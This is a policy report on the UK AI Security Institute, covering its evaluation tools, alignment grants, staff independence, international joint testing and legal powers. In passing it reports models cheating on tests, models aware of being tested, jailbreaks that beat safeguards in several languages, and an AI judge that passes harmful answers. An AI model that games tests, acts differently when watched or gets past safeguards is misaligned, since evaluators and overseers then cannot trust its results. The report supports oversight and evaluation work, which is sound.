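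Keeping the tests reliable still takes money. In January 2025, the institute began paying Arcadia Impact to run the shared library. That autumn, Arcadia asked for funding for the equivalent of three full-time staff, but budget limits and a new tax requirement cut its capacity from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 1.2. Arcadia asked private donors for $50,000 and received it.

Arcadia's appeal described faults that staff at the institute and CAISI had reported. Some tests crashed, and others failed unnoticed because a tool was badly configured or a model had cheated, so users had to spend time checking the tests themselves. People were relying on this code in pre-deployment testing, a use that many of those who wrote it had not had in mind. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the library and accepts code only from contributors it has approved. Anyone else who finds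 a fault can upload the log that shows it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the standard for public bodies, AI companies and commercial testing firms. They think this would lower costs for new firms and give British ones an advantage, but would need sustained government support. In 2025 the institute did not fully fund the upkeep even of tests its own staff used.

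## Do the institute's research grants influence safety research?

The institute's grants have paid economists, mathematicians and computer scientists to work on AI safety, but no frontier developer is publicly known to have adopted a result of that work. Most of the money went to projects announced in February 2026, which have had less than a year to produce results. The institute doesn't need access to unreleased models to give out grants, but its largest programme, the Alignment Project, relies partly on money and computing time from companies whose models it tests.

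### The three programmes

| Programme | Launched | Total | Each award | Projects | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety grants | Announced May 2024 | £4 million, of a planned £8.5 million | Up to £200,000 | 20 | AI in public services, workplaces and infrastructure; disinformation; privacy |
| Challenge Fund | 5 March 2025 | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | Unknown | Misuse, safeguards, critical systems, human oversight |
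| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £15 million at launch, later over £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | Over 60 | Keeping AI under human control and in line with people's intentions |

The systemic grants were for research on what happens when hospitals, courts, banks and other institutions come to rely on AI. Researchers in any field could apply if they were based in Britain (UK government, *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, 2024). The government promised to release the remaining £4.5 million in later phases (UK government, *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*), but there is no public sign of those phases.

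More than 300 teams applied for grants. Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, led the assessment, and the institute then chose the winners, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. The winners included studies of disinformation during security incidents and of AI agents in judicial decisions. A few projects, such as one at Oxford on the safety of agents that operate a computer, dealt with problems that developers could fix. But most were meant to help organisations that use AI, so this programme is a poor test of whether grants influence developers.

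The Challenge Fund opened 19 days after the institute changed its name and covered subjects closer to the institute's security work. Universities and non-profits in any country could apply. The institute gave priority to research that would not happen without its support, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* told applicants that the institute might use their results in its own model testing. Applications closed on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's site for tenders. The number of awards isn't public.

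The Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The project's backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, British research funders and several philanthropic funds. Some backers fund particular projects. For example, a Canadian research programme funded four Canadian researchers, two of them at the Alberta institute Amii (2026).

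In February 2026 the government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round would open that summer. By August the institute was telling applicants in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. No new programme appears to have opened in 2026.

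The institute gave no reason for the change, but it may have lacked the staff to run a second round. Its alignment team ran the fund, and in June the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and two colleagues from that team had helped to found Resolution, a non-profit that plans to have 40 to 80 staff working on alignment within two years.

### How a grant is meant to work

The institute publishes a list of open problems, sorted by discipline so that an economist or a cognitive scientist can find questions that suit their training. Applicants can also propose other problems, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* refers them to similar lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research.

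According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), shortlisted applicants spend about three weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor, who is a member of the institute's staff. A separate panel then assesses the proposals, and a selection board decides which to fund. Successful researchers usually receive the money monthly in arrears, as they reach agreed milestones, and typically have a monthly call with their sponsor. They can also ask for cloud computing, which allows larger experiments than most universities can afford. Instead of a grant, for-profit companies may receive venture capital in exchange for shares.

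Researchers own what they produce, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence that it can extend to others. A developer could therefore get permission to use a result, or read the published paper, but it is not required to do either.

Developers have some reason to want this research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that AI companies are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research. OpenAI also wants outsiders to explore ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. If the grants turn out to be useful for developing such ideas, their value may not be visible for years.

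### From award to result

One of the funded projects studies models' awareness of being tested, a problem that already affects the institute's own tests. In February 2026 the ELLIS Institute (2026), a research centre in Tübingen, Germany, announced a two-year grant that pays for five full-time researchers. The project should run until about early 2028. That is a normal length for academic research, but AI companies may release several generations of models by then.

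Another project has already led to a paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), funded by the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder. Developers use alignment midtraining to teach a model how it should behave, after its initial training on a huge body of text and before its later training as an assistant. OpenAI published research on the method in March, and Anthropic published related work in May.

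Independent researchers can usefully check a method that companies are considering, since the companies may be too optimistic about their own ideas. But here the academics were following the developers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have changed its training because of the paper, so the grant is not known to have influenced either company. If either had made such a change, Coefficient Giving would also deserve part of the credit.

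The projects the institute gives as examples of its funding vary widely. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Part of their work concerns AI systems designed to forget things, which might allow kinds of control that don't work on people. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. No developer is publicly known to have adopted either project's results.

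The people who ran the fund have been pessimistic about how often such research reaches developers. When they launched Resolution, Irving and his co-founders wrote that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory had yet affected how companies build frontier models. They weren't assessing the grants, and they had a reason to stress other organisations' failures because they were arguing for a new one. But their claim is a reason for caution about the more theoretical projects, which face the same difficulty.

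### Is £27 million a lot?

The alignment project's initial £15 million, or about $20 million, was a substantial sum for this field in 2025. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, had given to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. But ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, was spending far more, £59 million, on a single programme called Safeguarded AI.

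By July 2026, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had granted Resolution up to $160 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million). According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of this depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The Alignment Project, which had hundreds of proposals to compare, announced its awards more than five months after its application deadline.

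The Resolution grant was Coefficient Giving's largest for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), so it isn't typical. Most of the money will also stay inside one organisation, whereas the institute paid for 60 projects, averaging about £450,000 each. The institute's money is therefore now most useful for bringing in people a large safety organisation might not hire, such as an economist who wants to keep a university job.

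### Who sets the agenda?

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the project's total funding. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, a partner from the start, were to provide computing resources. The UK AI Security Institute says the project's advisers "guide the direction and research focus". They include a researcher at Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board. The institute could therefore favour research that these companies want, or avoid questions that might embarrass them.

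OpenAI says its money had no influence on the selection and only allowed the fund to support more projects that experts had already reviewed. This is plausible, because applications had closed in September 2025 and OpenAI's contribution was not announced until February. The published problem list probably reflects the interests of the institute's own staff more than those of the companies. It gives a lot of space to theory, whereas Irving and his co-founders complain that safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to a few, mostly experimental approaches. The institute also acknowledges that some subjects on the list have more detail because it and its collaborators had worked on them.

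The fund's rules allow funders more influence than OpenAI's statement suggests. Some funders may score applications by their own methods, and publication restrictions can vary by funder. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants to check these restrictions with the funder before sharing their results. No company is publicly known to have blocked a paper, but a rule against doing so would protect researchers better than an assurance from one donor.

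The advisory board is another possible source of conflicts of interest. Bengio is a member, and LawZero, which he founded, received a grant. Nothing public suggests that he took part in that decision. Under the rules, the institute must consider conflicts of interest and the selection board makes the final choice, but the rules don't list the selection board's members. Alignment is a small field, so a selection board with no ties to any applicant would have had less expertise.

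### Should the institute be a research funder?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that the institute should avoid "becoming a research funder" because this could overstretch its technical staff, who are its most critical asset. When they wrote this in November 2026, the institute had been funding research for about two years.

The Alignment Project shows why they might worry. Research sponsors had to judge the quality of the eligible applications, and the original timetable allowed eight days between the deadline and the first results. Sponsors then helped shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. If each of the 60 projects has the usual monthly call, staff now have about 60 calls a month, and some of those staff could otherwise be testing models.

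The case for the grants is that researchers receive expert attention as well as money. An economist new to AI safety may need someone to explain which problems matter and which others have already solved. OpenAI cited the institute's expertise and existing selection process as reasons for trusting it with the money. The grants also let the institute support safety research when a company or the White House prevents it from testing a model, although the companies that contribute to the grants could stop.

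The two positions overlap. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to work with ARIA on a few large research problems, help set priorities and lend its technical staff. In the systemic programme, research councils already did much of the assessment, while the institute made the final choice. If the institute left the paperwork to others and concentrated on choosing problems and advising researchers, it could keep most of the benefit and free some staff for testing.

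### What would show that the grants worked?

There appears to be no public evaluation of any of the three programmes. Each Alignment Project team must submit a final report, with an impact assessment if the fund requires one, so the institute should eventually have the material for an evaluation. It is not known to have promised to publish these reports. The institute could probably evaluate the systemic projects first, because their findings were due within 12 months of the awards, which it had announced by mid-2025.

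The clearest evidence that the grants influence developers would be a system card or technical paper in which a company credited a funded project for a change to its training or monitoring. The number of published papers would be much weaker evidence, since many of the funded researchers would have published something anyway. To find out whether the grants brought new people into the field, the institute could check how many recipients still worked on AI safety two years after their grants ended.

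It could also compare the 60 projects that won Alignment Project grants with the 41 that were shortlisted but not funded. The panel presumably chose the stronger proposals, so the two groups would differ. But if most of the 41 teams found money elsewhere and did the same research, the grants probably made little difference to what researchers worked on. Unfunded teams have become more likely to find other money since 2025, as philanthropic funding has grown.

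## Does hiring from AI companies cost the institute its independence?

There is little public evidence that hiring from AI companies has made the institute less independent. Two of its most senior technical leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but its testers have published damaging results about OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. The institute's need for permission to test unreleased models is probably a bigger threat to its independence, and it would need that permission regardless of where it hired its staff.

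### Who has led the institute?

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June 2023, when the institute was still a taskforce. Hogarth (2024) announced in *AI Safety Institute* that Geoffrey Irving was joining from Google DeepMind and Chris Summerfield from Oxford. The institute then had 23 technical researchers. Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he had also led a team at OpenAI. Markson (2025) reports in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* that Jade Leung was OpenAI's governance lead before she joined the institute.

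The other details below come from UK AISI's website, the government's biography *Nate Burnikell*, Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* and UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

| Person | Role at the institute | Background | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair from June 2023 | Technology investor and entrepreneur | Still listed as chair in June 2026 |
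| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer until September 2026 | OpenAI | Vice-chair, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Co-founder of Resolution, a non-profit |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford | Still listed in June 2026 |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director, autumn 2025 to August 2026 | Chief AI officer at GCHQ, an intelligence agency | Back at GCHQ |
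| Henry de Zoete | Director from August 2026 | Prime minister's AI adviser; start-up founder | In post |
| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer from August 2026 | Civil servant, with the taskforce before it became the institute | In post |

By late November 2026 the institute's careers page listed Irving as its former chief scientist. He and Leung, its two best-known recruits from developers, had left their full-time posts, and the two people running the institute had built their careers in government.

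Nobody in the table is known to have gone on to a frontier developer. No public record shows where more junior staff went, and some may well have joined a developer.

The best-known move from British AI policy to a developer is Matt Clifford's. He helped build the taskforce that became the institute, and later advised the prime minister on AI. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America, including Britain's. He first planned to remain chair of ARIA, the public research agency, which buys Anthropic's software. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that a government department had reviewed and accepted the overlap, provided he stepped back from any business where a conflict of interest could arise.

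Matt Clifford announced his resignation as chair of Aria five days after starting at Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called his holding both roles a "clear conflict of interest", according to *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026). Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper, and he was not leaving a job at the institute. But the case shows that MPs may reject an arrangement that officials considered safe. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the institute, has also taken roles at Anthropic and Microsoft.

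### How does the institute recruit?

Civil service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition, but the law lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. The institute asked for help in 2024 because good AI researchers expect to start work at a company about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

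The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which let the institute fill a certain type of role several times without seeking approval for each person. In return, the institute must interview candidates on both technical skill and behaviour, and report whom it appoints. The Commission was satisfied enough with the reporting to raise the institute's allowance, and has since offered the same approach to other organisations.

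The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people appointed to the institute, including the heads of testing and alignment. The threshold depends on salary as well as rank, so the list also includes software engineers. All 15 had temporary 24-month appointments.

The institute's pay is generous for the civil service but low for the AI industry. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a job advert, puts most offers for technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, outside the usual pay framework for the government's digital specialists. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and a "technical allowance" adds £70,395, so almost half the pay is a supplement for scarce skills. The employer also contributes 28.97% of the base salary to a pension.

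Anthropic has advertised a British job at £250,000 to £270,000 plus shares. A job-board copy of its advert for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* in London, a post much like some of the institute's own, gives a range of 260,000 to 370,000, presumably in pounds. The bottom of each range is over £100,000 above the institute's highest salary.

The government could afford to narrow the pay gap. Paying 100 technical staff an extra £105,000 each would cost £10.5 million a year, about a sixth of the £66 million annual budget listed on the institute's website in June 2026. Most of them would still earn less than Anthropic pays, and they would not receive shares.

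### Why would a testing body want company staff?

A developer can usefully share details of its safeguards only with testers who understand them. Someone who has built such safeguards knows what to ask for and can see what is missing from the answer. If the testers then find something the developer did not know, its engineers have a reason to keep talking to them.

Weak testers are also easy to mislead, even by accident. An inexperienced team might have believed the low scores of the faulty early version of o1 and told ministers that the model was not very capable. The institute's staff noticed the fault and worked around it. A company that wanted to make its model look weaker would also find it harder to fool them.

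The testers' expertise also makes a bad result harder for developers to dismiss. If less skilled testers had reported the automated jailbreak of February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI could more easily have blamed it on a mistake in the test.

Not everyone at the institute needs to have worked for a developer. Summerfield came from a university and Beaumont from an intelligence agency, and outsiders can learn a lot from months of work on a company's systems. But some knowledge, such as how a company decides that a model is ready for release, is hard to get without having worked at one.

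### How could those ties soften the testing?

People who trained in the same few laboratories may share assumptions about which dangers matter and how to measure them. For example, the institute and Anthropic both test models with Petri, so both could miss a fault that Petri doesn't detect. This overlap need not come from hiring, though, since a university team might have chosen Petri too.

Future employment is a more personal worry. Staff on two-year contracts have to think early about their next job, and developers offer some of the best-paid ones. Staff who took a large pay cut to join the government presumably care about more than money, but two years of lower pay can also be a good investment if a developer hires them afterwards.

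The effect probably depends on the person's role at the institute. A tester who breaks a company's safeguards shows the skill that the company wants to hire, so ambition may make that tester try harder. An official who recommends strict regulation, or publicly accuses a company of breaking a promise, is less likely to impress that company as a future employer. Hopes of a job at a developer are therefore more likely to soften policy advice than test results.

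A staff member's move to an AI company can do harm even if they behaved perfectly in government. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy argued to the Guardian, according to The Next Web's summary, that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can make it harder for the state to argue for caution later. A former tester would also know which attacks the institute tries and what it can't yet measure. The institute has to trust former staff to keep such knowledge confidential, much as companies have to trust the institute with their secrets.

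Financial interests are easier to deal with, because an official can sell shares. In the best-documented case, Hogarth became chair while holding investments in four companies within the taskforce's scope, including Anthropic, whose models the government already wanted to test.

### What safeguards exist, and can the public see them?

Hogarth agreed to sell his holdings in Anthropic and two smaller AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, the price was their value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he gained nothing from any later rise. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although officials did not consider it a conflict. He kept shares in Stability AI under an arrangement that prevents him from profiting personally.

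He remained a partner at the investment firm Plural but agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies within the institute's scope. The agreement makes an exception for collective funds in which he is only a minority passive investor.

| Safeguard | Whom it covers | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of shares | The chair | The companies and the pricing rule, not the amounts |
| Standing aside from procurement and investment decisions | The chair | The rule, not the occasions when he applied it |
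| Ban on passing confidential information to outside interests | The chair | The rule |
| Commission's monitoring of exceptional appointments | Staff hired without open competition | Names, job titles and contract lengths of senior appointees |
| Business Appointment Rules | Senior civil servants, diplomats and special advisers who leave for outside jobs | The rules; no decision about the institute's staff seems to be public |

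These safeguards are strongest for the chair, who does not run the tests. No comparable published statement seems to cover the technical staff, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them still hold shares from an earlier job. The institute may collect that information privately. The Commission's list omits previous employers, so the public can't use it to count the senior staff who came from developers.

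Even the chair's declaration is out of date. The department last updated it in February 2025. It lists his term as ending on 9 December 2025, but the institute's website still named him as chair six months later.

The Business Appointment Rules can delay a staff member's move to a company or limit what they do there, such as lobbying former colleagues. At ministers' request, the Civil Service Commission reviewed the rules and published recommendations for modernising them on 17 November 2026. A researcher might refuse a two-year contract at the institute if stricter rules meant a long wait before their next job, and the institute can't offer enough money to make up for that.

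### Has the institute gone easy on anyone?

The institute published its unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra while OpenAI was selling the model. If former employees protected their old companies, OpenAI should have benefited most, because both Leung and Irving had worked there.

Anthropic has fared no better, as the launch-day jailbreak of Fable 5 and the reports on Mythos 5's behaviour in July 2026 show. It still supplied the institute with Mythos 5.2 before release that autumn, so the embarrassment did not end the relationship.

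Google DeepMind has faced less public scrutiny because the institute has said so little about Gemini. Irving once worked for Google DeepMind, but he had also worked for OpenAI, so his career doesn't explain the difference. Google's late delivery of Gemini 2.5 Pro or an undisclosed condition on publication might explain some of it.

The institute has also not disclosed other information, which has suited developers. The Frontier AI Trends Report left models unnamed, sparing the companies direct comparison. Others, not the institute, revealed that it had received Gemini 2.5 Pro late and did not have Mythos 5.1.

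The institute has criticised models much more readily than companies' decisions. It will say that a safeguard failed, but it did not publicly object when a developer delivered a model late or when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 before the institute could verify the repairs. Sympathy with the companies could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that the institute is not a regulator and ministers refuse to discuss which models it can access. Civil servants who had never worked in industry would have had to stay silent too.

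### Would university researchers be more independent?

If the government replaced every former company employee at the institute with an academic, the new staff would have fewer friends at OpenAI and no shares to sell. But they would still need OpenAI's permission to test its next model before release, and would know that they might lose it by making a harsh public statement.

Personal ties have not protected that access. The institute did not get access to Mythos 5.1 even though Leung was still its chief technology officer, and British testers and American engineers could not have overruled the White House, however much they trusted each other.

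The two kinds of dependence need different remedies. Publishing staff members' shareholdings and past employers would be an inexpensive way to let outsiders check for conflicts of interest. But a company could still respond to the institute's criticism by withholding its next model.

Losing access would also make it harder to hire. The AI Security Institute lists pre-release access to frontier models and the chance to work with leading AI companies among the benefits of working there. For a researcher who could earn twice as much at Anthropic, that access is one of the main reasons to choose the government. If developers stopped sharing their models, the institute could soon lose some of the people who know how to test them.

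## What has the UK achieved in the international network of AI institutes?

Britain has helped ten governments compare how they test AI models and agree on some common methods. There is no public evidence that their network has obtained an unreleased model for a member, or that it helped when the White House asked companies in September 2026 to keep new models from the institute. The institute has done more work on frontier models with its American counterpart alone, but that partnership did not prevent the request either.

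### From Seoul to San Diego

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of a statement on cooperation in AI safety science, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its members first met in San Francisco that November: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its *Mission Statement* (2024), the network said that members would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to minimise harm. It announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch.

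In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* highlighted the removal of a word that Britain and the United States had already dropped from the names of their own institutes. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the new name to the network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development.

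The American government described its aims in more political terms. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI, the American institute, takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The network's narrower focus on measurement probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. The United States was not listed as a participant in the network's mid-2025 joint test, but CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting five months later.

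Britain became the network's coordinator when the network changed its name. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set the main task for 2026 as turning members' shared lessons into detailed guidance. The network completed its first guidance document that July, so Britain delivered what it had promised. Completing the document does not show how much it matters to frontier developers.

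### The three joint tests

| Results published | Models | Subjects | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking | Singapore, UK; Australia and Japan repeated parts |
| July 2025 | Four main models, all unnamed | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking | Singapore, UK, EU, Australia; France and South Korea ran variations |

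The three teams used the first exercise to find out how well they could work together, so they chose public tests that they knew were probably too easy for the model.

For the second, members translated over 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore's institute collected the models' answers, an AI judge marked them, and native speakers checked the marks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks.

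The AI judge disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. It often wrongly accepted answers in which a model gave a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about testing its DNA. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a professional. The judge accepted the answer, but the human marker thought it encouraged the user.

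The UK led the exercise's hacking tests. Its team ran Mistral Large on Cybench's 40 hacking challenges in English and Korean, and gave the model 13,000 prompts from a French test, ten times each. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no scores for these tests, but reports that agreeing on prompts in advance and using Inspect saved time compared with the first exercise.

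The third exercise tested agents, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives its full results. In the tests of fraud and data leaks, one model behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. The agents were less dangerous than those figures suggest, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or by using its tools incorrectly. Each agent attempted only 156 tasks per language, and it attempted each task only once.

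Britain again led the work on hacking. The British, European and Australian teams ran two open-weight models on Cybench and an easier set of 79 tasks, changing one setting at a time. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* warns that this might not be true of more capable models. The 2.5 million limit did later hold back GPT-5.5 in the institute's own tests.

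Members did not share the work equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running a model in any of them. There is no record of Canada running one either, so national income can't be the whole explanation. Both countries may have preferred other work. But a member that only translates prompts and marks answers does not learn to run a test on its own, which limits how much testing capacity Britain has helped to spread.

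Adan and colleagues count only these three published exercises, so the network seems to have published none in the 16 months before their study. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes a smaller follow-up that tested whether agents leak data during routine work.

### Why do two competent teams get different scores?

In the first exercise, all three teams gave Llama the same school maths problems, along with eight worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. Llama scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one.

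The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they traced the gap to the limit on answer length and the way the software picked out the final answer from the surrounding text. A model that reasons step by step gives its answer last, so a low limit can cut it off before it reaches the answer. A strict program may also mark "18 dollars" wrong when the recorded answer is "18". After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

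On the reading test, the scores differed because the teams had deliberately written different prompts.

| Team | Examples shown | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3% |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5% |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7% |

All of these scores are valid, but the American one is a better estimate of what the model can do because that team had spent more time getting the best performance from it. The British score is closer to what a user would get from a simple request.

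A setting can also affect two models differently. *Temperature* controls how random a model's choice of words is. In the third exercise, a higher temperature made one model worse at hacking but hardly affected the other. Seah and colleagues suspected that other settings protected the second model by stopping it from choosing very unlikely words. They identify the sensitive model as Model E in two separate analyses, but the AI Security Institute's summary names Model F, which is probably a mistake.

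These differences could affect whether a company releases a model. Suppose a company had decided that a model scoring 80% or more on a hacking test was too dangerous to release. With a spread like the one on the reading test, the American team's score would have been above that threshold and the other two teams' scores below it. The company could then choose the result it preferred. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds, so agreed testing methods would make that choice harder to defend.

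### The first best practice document

Network members met with people from industry and civil society in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) at the same time.

The document recommends that testers decide what they want to measure before they choose a test, and that they mark every model's answers by the same criteria. But testers may need to adapt the prompt to each model if they want to find its best performance.

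A tester who adjusts a prompt until the model does well on a set of questions, and then reports the score on those questions, will exaggerate the model's ability. The document therefore suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the questions for improving the prompt and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

Testers should also run each question several times, check an AI judge's scores against those of human markers, and keep complete logs. They should record whether the model's safeguards were on and report any sign that the model had identified the question as a test. Several of these recommendations address problems that the joint exercises exposed.

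The advice is sensible, but it covers little of UK AISI's most important work. It leaves out red-teaming of safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether AI helps novices do harm, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Early or special access is most useful for these tests. UK AISI says the network plans to focus particularly on agents next.

No developer is known to have promised to follow the document. It is mainly for third-party evaluators, especially new ones with little money, and its stated purpose is to support AI adoption. A developer could follow all of it and still refuse to let an outsider test a model before release.

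The document's content is only partly Britain's work. It recommends both Inspect and Singapore's equivalent, Moonshot, and draws on the British institute's guidance about getting the best performance out of a model. But it is based mainly on draft guidelines from NIST, CAISI's parent body. NIST had already written in February 2026 that the members' emerging consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work.

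### The British and American institutes

The UK and US institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024, seven months before the network's launch. Ilott and Leung described its aim as an "interoperable" capability, which in practice meant the teams could run tests together and compare results. Later that year, they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release.

The partnership continued after the change of government in Washington. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI to focus on the security of AI systems and on helping industry develop voluntary standards. The focus on security matched the British institute's own shift. The two institutes worked on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards that summer, later wrote a joint paper on analysing test logs, and tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in July 2026.

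In 2024 the two institutes published detailed joint reports on unreleased American models, but their best-known joint test of 2026 was of a Chinese model that had already been released. They may still cooperate on unreleased American models, but no longer publicly.

The AI Security Institute's relationship with CAISI also gave Britain little protection. The September request came from the White House, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. There is no public sign that CAISI asked for the restriction or tried to stop it.

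### Has the network influenced developers?

The second joint exercise taught developers some useful lessons, such as that safeguards were weak against jailbreaks in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. But Vij and colleagues labelled the models only as A and B when reporting the scores, so readers can't tell whether Mistral's or Google's did worse. They also accepted that developers might already know about some of the problems. Neither company is publicly known to have changed a model as a result.

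The network's tests did not require privileged access either. The first two exercises used open-weight models. The third included a closed model, but its developer is not known to have given the network privileged access.

One institute could also help another by testing a model and sharing the results. In the clearest example, which predates the network, the British institute shared its pre-release test results for the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the American institute, but did not give it access to the model. The American institute did not sign its own access agreements until August 2024.

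In September 2026 Britain needed the same help in return. If CAISI had tested Mythos 5.1, it could have shared its findings with the British institute, and ministers would have had some warning about the model's abilities. Neither institute has reported such an exchange, though one may have happened privately.

The network was poorly placed to do more because one of its own members was restricting access. A report in The Straits Times described the October reversal as a softening of the American stance on international AI safety efforts. But the only reported explanation for the reversal was lobbying by a British minister, and no other network member is known to have intervened.

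## Would legal powers have delivered more?

A British law could probably have made Google give the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, and might have brought in companies that have no visible arrangement with the institute. It would have helped much less against the White House's request of September 2026. Labour has promised binding rules for the most powerful models since 2024 but has not passed any, so ministers must either keep asking developers for models or seek the power to demand them.

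### From promise to postponement

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Ministers had reportedly delayed the plan by February 2025.

By that summer the government's position had changed. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it planned to give the institute statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the government that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" by existing regulators. That makes sense for a hospital that uses AI to read scans, because a health regulator can judge the results, but it does little about an unreleased general-purpose model, which has no point of use yet.

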